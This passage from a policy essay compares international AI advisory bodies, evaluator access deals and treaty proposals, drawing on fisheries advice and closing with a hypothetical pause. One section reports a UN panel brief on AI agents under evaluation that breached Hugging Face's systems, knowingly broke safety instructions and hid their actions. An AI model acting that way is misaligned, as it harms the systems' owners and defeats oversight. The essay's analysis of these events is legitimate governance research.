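| Cautious panel | 90 | 90 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Bold panel | 50 | 70 | 1.40 | 30 |

The bold panel achieved three times the cut that the cautious panel did, even though ministers followed all of the cautious panel's advice and seemed to ignore the bold panel's. If the ministers had been planning to cut to 90 anyway, the cautious panel's advice made no difference.

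The European record fits this worry, although it can't prove that the scientists trimmed their advice. Carpenter and colleagues cite an earlier study of 1984 to 1992, which found good compliance only when the proposed changes were small. In their own data, the countries facing the deepest cuts under ICES advice tended to exceed it the most, and differences in the advised change accounted for a little over half of the variation between countries. Some of that is arithmetic, since ministers who keep last year's limit will exceed the advice by more when the advised cut is deeper. The fall in the average excess by 2015 is ambiguous for the same reason. Ministers may have become more willing to follow the advice, or some stocks may have recovered enough that the scientists no longer asked for such deep cuts.

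A panel's effect is the difference between the limit governments adopt and the one they would have chosen without the panel. Nobody can observe the latter, but the previous year's limit and any proposals governments made before the advice came out are rough substitutes. Years in which the experts called for a large cut, say more than 20 per cent, are worth examining separately. To find out whether the experts held back, researchers can compare their advice with their early drafts, any dissenting opinions, and estimates by scientists who do not need governments to accept their findings.

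## Today's AI panels and the treaties proposed for them

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has so far published a preliminary report and one shorter brief, and it is too early to measure whether they have changed what governments do. The panel's experts approve their own text, an important similarity to the ozone treaty's technology panel, TEAP. But the panel has no agreed target against which to read its findings, and governments are not required to do anything in response to its reports.

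### What the UN panel may study, and who sits on it

The General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the panel to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel must give governments one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and it may add thematic briefs on subjects it chooses.

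That is a far broader question than the one TEAP answered about methyl chloroform. The July 2026 report covers seven fields, including agriculture, child safety and security, and it has the same weakness that Parson saw in the IPCC's work on cutting emissions. A government that wanted to set a limit would need a narrow answer, such as which models can already complete a certain class of hacking tasks. The resolution has no procedure for asking the panel such a question, although the panel has offered to take on tasks that member states set.

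The resolution also confines the panel to the non-military domain. The panel can examine how a model's hacking ability could help criminals, but not how militaries could use it. Much of the resistance to a limit would come from governments seeking a military lead, so the panel has to leave out a large part of what those governments would be arguing about.

The Secretary-General held an open call for members, which drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. He recommended forty people, and the Assembly appointed them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and the United States and China have two each. Governments could nominate candidates, but candidates did not need a government's support, whereas members of TEAP do.

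In February 2026, before the panel had produced any findings, the United States demanded a recorded vote on the forty nominees and called the panel and its associated talks a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports a vote of 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members took no recorded position. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, whom it accused of close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one nominee.

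The vote was lopsided, but the American objection matters more than a single vote because most of the computing power behind leading AI is in the United States. American officials can dismiss an unwelcome finding by pointing out that their government never accepted the panel. The panel's two American members don't solve this problem, since they serve in a personal capacity.

Members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests as candidates and throughout their terms. The resolution doesn't require anyone to publish those disclosures, and it has no equivalent of TEAP's vote to recuse a member. The Council on Foreign Relations counts four members out of forty whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, a far smaller share than industry had on TEAP in its early years. Such members may know things that outside researchers don't, but readers need to know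 what each member stands to gain.

In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found no declarations of individual interests in the July report. The report names the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. They do not accuse anyone of capture, but they recommend published declarations and a standing committee with rules on recusal. The panel could adopt both quite cheaply.

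### Consensus among forty experts

Neither governments nor the UN approve the panel's text. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries and now writes for the Council on Foreign Relations, recalls that his side wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel's administration and a larger one in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel. The two sides also could not agree on detailed rules of procedure, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own rules.

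The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published on 1 July. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and one of the panel's two co-chairs, told the General Assembly in June that national differences had caused surprisingly little trouble and that members from every region agreed on the great majority of issues. But she warned that forty scientists who have to agree will "build toward the center", and that governments should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

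That is a useful warning, but it doesn't show governments how much more worried some members are. Suppose 25 members put the chance of some disaster at 1 per cent and the other 15 put it at 10 per cent. All 40 could sign a statement that the chance is "at least 1 per cent", although their average estimate is about 4.4 per cent. A government deciding whether to pay for a precaution would want to see both figures.

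The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its preliminary report as a "broad consensus" and expects no member to endorse every point. Readers can therefore infer that some members probably disagreed with parts of it, but not how many or with which parts. TEAP's rules require its committees' reports to reflect dissent. The AI panel says its own mandate includes documenting disagreements, so Tucker and colleagues have good reason to object that it smoothed them over. Lack of time is a fair excuse for the preliminary report, because members had less than three months between their only retreat, in Madrid in April, and the deadline. It will be a weaker excuse for the first full annual report in 2027.

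Only experts approve the panel's text, as a legal trigger requires, but its findings don't trigger any obligations. Governments may have found it easier to give up control of the text because it could not oblige them to act.

### Where the findings go

The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its report. Governments, companies and other groups meet there every year for up to two days. At the July launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The first Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later.

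UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement found by the Dialogue's co-chairs: AI holds promise for development, but this needs to be weighed against its risks; countries have very unequal access to computing power, data and skills; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no government or company can govern AI alone. A government could accept all four without changing its laws, and none of them sets a numerical limit.

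The second Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that their job is harder than their predecessors' because they must also hold consultations among governments to reach "common understandings on priority areas". These will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. Governments could use the consultations to choose one danger and ask the panel for a measurable limit, though the mandate doesn't require anything so specific.

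The panel's findings rank lowest on the scale of legal force, which runs from publication to conclusiveness. The nearest thing to a duty to consider them is a paragraph that "encourages" UN agencies to take the panel's work into account when they help countries build their AI capacity. That paragraph does not apply to the governments that could restrain a leading developer. Overrides also cannot be measured, because governments have not asked the panel for a limit from which they could depart.

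During the 2027 review, the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference, about 17 months before the members' terms end on 11 February 2029. The resolution doesn't specify what happens if the Assembly makes no decision. The United States could not end the panel alone, and February's vote suggests that most states would keep it. But the panel relies on existing UN resources and voluntary donations, which are easier to withhold than a vote. Experts who want their mandate renewed also have some reason to avoid a dispute in the spring of 2027. A cautious report would win more agreement, as in the fishing example, but might have less effect.

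### The brief of September 2026

The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), was a frank assessment of how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published it on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York. It concluded that safeguards were falling behind capabilities and that stopping the incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable agents. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

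The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* drew on disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by the evaluator METR, and wider research. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might borrow, but made no recommendations and gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

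The panel released the brief within about two months of the last events it covered, in July, far faster than an IPCC assessment. But it was an unedited advance version, and Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Accepting less scrutiny for more speed seems reasonable when a danger changes every few months, provided the panel corrects mistakes openly.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the agents did roughly what their builders had set them up to do, and that the panel treated a company's poor oversight as a technical problem with models. They would rather rely on corporate liability, which doesn't depend on disputed predictions of catastrophe. They also object to language that gives the agents human motives.

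The panel had acknowledged the overlooked security, and the critics themselves say the brief discusses liability and how hard it is to apply to advanced AI. The two explanations are also compatible. If a car's brakes fail, engineers can study the brakes while a court holds the carmaker responsible. But the panel can favour one policy over another by its choice of explanation, even if it never recommends anything. Readers who blame the company's conduct will look to existing law, while those who blame current training methods will want new rules for training.

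### The International AI Safety Report and the government institutes

Two other international efforts cover some of the same ground. One is the International AI Safety Report, which the British government announced at its AI summit in November 2023. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, the government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the work, which produced an interim version in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. A second full report followed in February 2026. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) states the aim as a shared and current understanding of what advanced AI can do and how it might be dangerous. As at the UN, the experts work from existing literature.

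An international panel of advisers comments on the drafts, but Bengio and the writing team decide what goes in. Nominating an adviser does not mean that a government endorses the conclusions. Outside reviewers have included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Their review helps catch technical errors but also gives the companies an early chance to dispute the drafts. The finished reports go to a series of AI summits, where governments make voluntary commitments.

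The Safety Report is more useful than the UN panel's report to anyone drafting a limit because its subject is narrower. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. His double role may prevent accidental contradictions between the two reports, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

Several governments have also set up institutes that test AI models. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024. China was not among them. The network compares testing methods and runs joint exercises. In late 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UN panel lists the network among several forums it calls "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

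| Body | Who commissions the work | Who signs the text | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | The General Assembly, though the panel chooses its briefs | Forty experts, by broad consensus | A presentation at the Dialogue |
| International AI Safety Report | The British government | The chair and writing team | Nothing; summits may discuss it |
| Network of institutes | Member governments | The institutes that ran the test | Nothing under international law |

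Unlike the other two, the institutes have staff who test models themselves. But they too mostly depend on companies to give them models before release.

### Evidence that companies choose to share

The UN panel described this problem in July. Companies know far more than anyone else about the systems they build, and they design most of the safety tests. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Without rigorous outside assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, the public's assurance that a model is safe "largely depends on developer goodwill".

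The panel's resolution likewise gives it no right to enter a company, question its staff, test a model or read the model's logs. Tucker and colleagues complained in July that the panel warned against developers' self-assessment and then relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The panel could hardly have avoided this, because there is little other evidence about the newest models. But it could label each finding with its source, so that governments would know which ones a company had supplied about itself.

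A panel that relies on disclosure can be misled even when every disclosed fact is true. Suppose one company has 10 serious incidents in a year and reports 8, while a more secretive rival has 20 and reports 2. A panel working from the public record would find four times as many incidents at the first company, although the second had twice as many. If governments then tightened the rules for the first, both companies would learn to report less. The September brief was possible only because two companies and an evaluator had published something to assess.

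Outside evaluators gained much better access during 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions. In June it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on less independent terms. METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

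Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR employees now had access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

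| Terms | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, early 2026 | The most capable internal models, with raw reasoning | Could redact; METR stated whether this affected its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, with raw reasoning | Had to approve the text |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Six people with access much like employees' | No veto; narrow redactions |
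| Four groups at OpenAI, November 2026 | Set by each agreement | Redactions and requests for delay |

The new terms are a real improvement, since an evaluator working inside a company can find things the company would not have thought to disclose. But the comparison with bank examiners goes too far. These evaluators are there only because a company agreed to have them, and they can only publish, while a bank can't send its examiner away and her regulator can order it to change. "Narrow" redactions can also remove a lot, as in METR's October assessment of Anthropic, where the company withheld most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

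The arrangement also gives China no reason to trust the results, because the companies are American and chose their own evaluators. American officials would presumably feel the same about a Chinese evaluator chosen by DeepSeek. Neither government is likely to give a UN team free access to its leading laboratories. A smaller step would be to let a few members of the UN panel, from several countries, read the unredacted evidence under strict confidentiality and publish one statement on whether it supported the evaluator's conclusions. METR already publishes a similar statement about its own redactions, but one signed by an American and a Chinese scientist would be much harder for either government to dismiss.

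### Who would set a limit, and who could stop it

Proposals for stronger arrangements differ most in whether they give anyone the power to decide. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) outlines four possible institutions. An expert commission would build agreement on the facts, and a governance organisation would set international standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A third institution would spread access to AI, and a fourth would carry out safety research. Separating the commission from the standard-setter follows the usual practice of keeping assessment apart from decision. But a standard would bind a company only after its government had put it into law, so the United States or China could block it at home by not legislating.

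In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), Pouget, Dennis and colleagues proposed two parallel reports, neither of which would set limits on AI. The UN would lead a broad assessment with wide political participation, and independent scientists would continue a narrower one on the risks of advanced AI. The reports would complement each other because governments would feel some ownership of the UN's report and could not hold up the scientists' report. This is close to what now exists, except that governments have less control over the UN's report than its political role might suggest.

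Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) wrote *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* for the negotiators who were then designing the UN panel. They sought to balance scientific rigour with political legitimacy, and they favoured supermajority voting. The effect of such a rule depends on the threshold and on who votes. Under a two-thirds rule, 14 of the panel's 40 members could block a text if the panel voted, and 65 of the UN's 193 member states could block it if all of those states voted. Under strict consensus, a single member or state could block it. The final resolution contains no voting rule for the panel.

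*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2025 that would go much further. Developers who trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to accept audits of the model, their security and their internal governance. The international network of AI institutes would oversee the audits and could halt development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The treaty would therefore give the institutes' findings legal force. It would fix the computing threshold and leave the institutes to judge the danger case by case, so governments would not have to renegotiate for each model.

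It would also change the institutes, which are now technical offices whose advice a minister can ignore, so governments have little reason to interfere with them. If an institute could vote to stop a project worth billions, its own government and the company behind the project would both want to influence its director. A government institute would find that pressure hard to resist, which is an argument for protecting its staff from dismissal before giving it such power.

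Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a stricter draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and track AI chips to check compliance. The highest estimate of the computation used to train an existing model is roughly 940 times that limit. The draft avoids most disputes over test scores, but both governments would have to give up far more at the start, and either could block it by refusing to join.

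By contrast, the limit on AI's general ability that Altman and Brockman proposed for OpenAI relies on agreement among the laboratories. Companies could adopt it faster than states could ratify a treaty, but it still has no numerical value and no one to enforce it.

| Proposal | Who sets the limit | Who can change it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | A governance organisation, through standards | The organisation | A state that does not put the standards into law |
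| Pouget and colleagues | Nobody; two reports inform governments | Not applicable | Governments may hold up the UN report, but not the other |
| Morse and colleagues | Nobody; the panel reports | Not applicable | A minority large enough to defeat the supermajority |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | The treaty sets the computing threshold; the institutes judge the risk | The treaty's members | Institutes that vote against a pause, or a state that stays out |
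| OpenAI | The laboratories | The laboratories | Any laboratory that refuses |

Only the Conditional AI Safety Treaty and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft contain a limit that could bind a state against its wishes, and no government has signed either. Both would also need a way to penalize states that stay out, such as restrictions on trade in chips.

### One finding under two procedures

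In a hypothetical case, governments have agreed on a capability threshold that bars developers from releasing any model that completes more than 50 per cent of a certain class of hacking tasks. On 1 February 2027, evaluators finish testing a new American model on 600 independent tasks. It completes 56 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 52 to 60. The whole interval lies above the limit, so the evaluators have shown about as clearly as a test can that the model has crossed it.

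Under the present UN process, the panel can't use the finding until it is public and so counts as existing research. Suppose the company asks for time to remove confidential details, and the evaluators publish on 1 March. If the panel works as fast as it did in September, it releases a brief around 1 May and presents it on 3 May to the Dialogue, where delegates make speeches but don't vote. The first Dialogue met in July 2026 and its co-chairs finished their summary in September, so a summary of this one might appear in July 2027.

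In September the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact. Suppose it adopts a resolution, by the same 117 votes to 2, urging the developer to withdraw the model. The resolution is a recommendation, so the company can ignore it. The UN Security Council can bind states, but a measure would need nine of its 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto it. More than seven months after the test, the company has broken no international rule by selling the model. If computing needs keep halving every eight months, other developers could by then match the model with a little over half the computing power.

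Regulators might act sooner under national or regional law. For example, if the company sold the model in the EU, the EU could investigate after an alert from its own panel. That investigation would not result from the UN panel's work.

Suppose instead that the Conditional AI Safety Treaty is in force among the network's ten founding members, and that they have added the same hacking limit to the audits. Suppose also that votes from seven of the ten institutes are enough to order a pause. The model's training used more computing power than the treaty's threshold, so the developer must already give auditors access. The auditors report on 1 February, and the institutes vote on 12 February.

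The vote is seven to three, so the pause takes effect and the American government has to enforce it. The company adds safeguards and submits the new version for testing on 600 fresh tasks. The new version completes 44 per cent of them, with an interval from 40 to 48, and on 12 April the institutes vote to let development resume. The finding has taken no more than two weeks to change what a company may do, and the pause has lasted two months.

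| Date in 2027 | Present UN process | Conditional treaty, with the added rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Evaluators finish, but the result is confidential | Auditors report to the institutes |
| 12 February | No decision | Seven to three for a pause |
| 1 March | Evaluators publish | Development remains paused |
| 12 April | Panel is drafting its brief | Institutes lift the pause after a second test |
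| 3 May | Panel presents the brief; no vote | No further decision needed |
| September | Assembly may recommend action | No further decision needed |

The treaty could easily fail, though. If the United States persuaded one more institute to change its vote, the result would be six to four and the model would stay in development. The American government could also refuse to enforce a pause it had voted against, and the other members would have to decide whether to punish it. China is outside the network, so it would have no obligations, and its developers could close two months of a lead that has recently averaged about four months.

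Bringing China in would help with the last problem, but China and the United States would probably both demand a veto over any pause. If the pause instead started automatically when the auditors reported, and lifting it took seven votes, the same vote of six to four would leave it in place. The American government would then have to win over three more institutes to lift the pause on its company's model.
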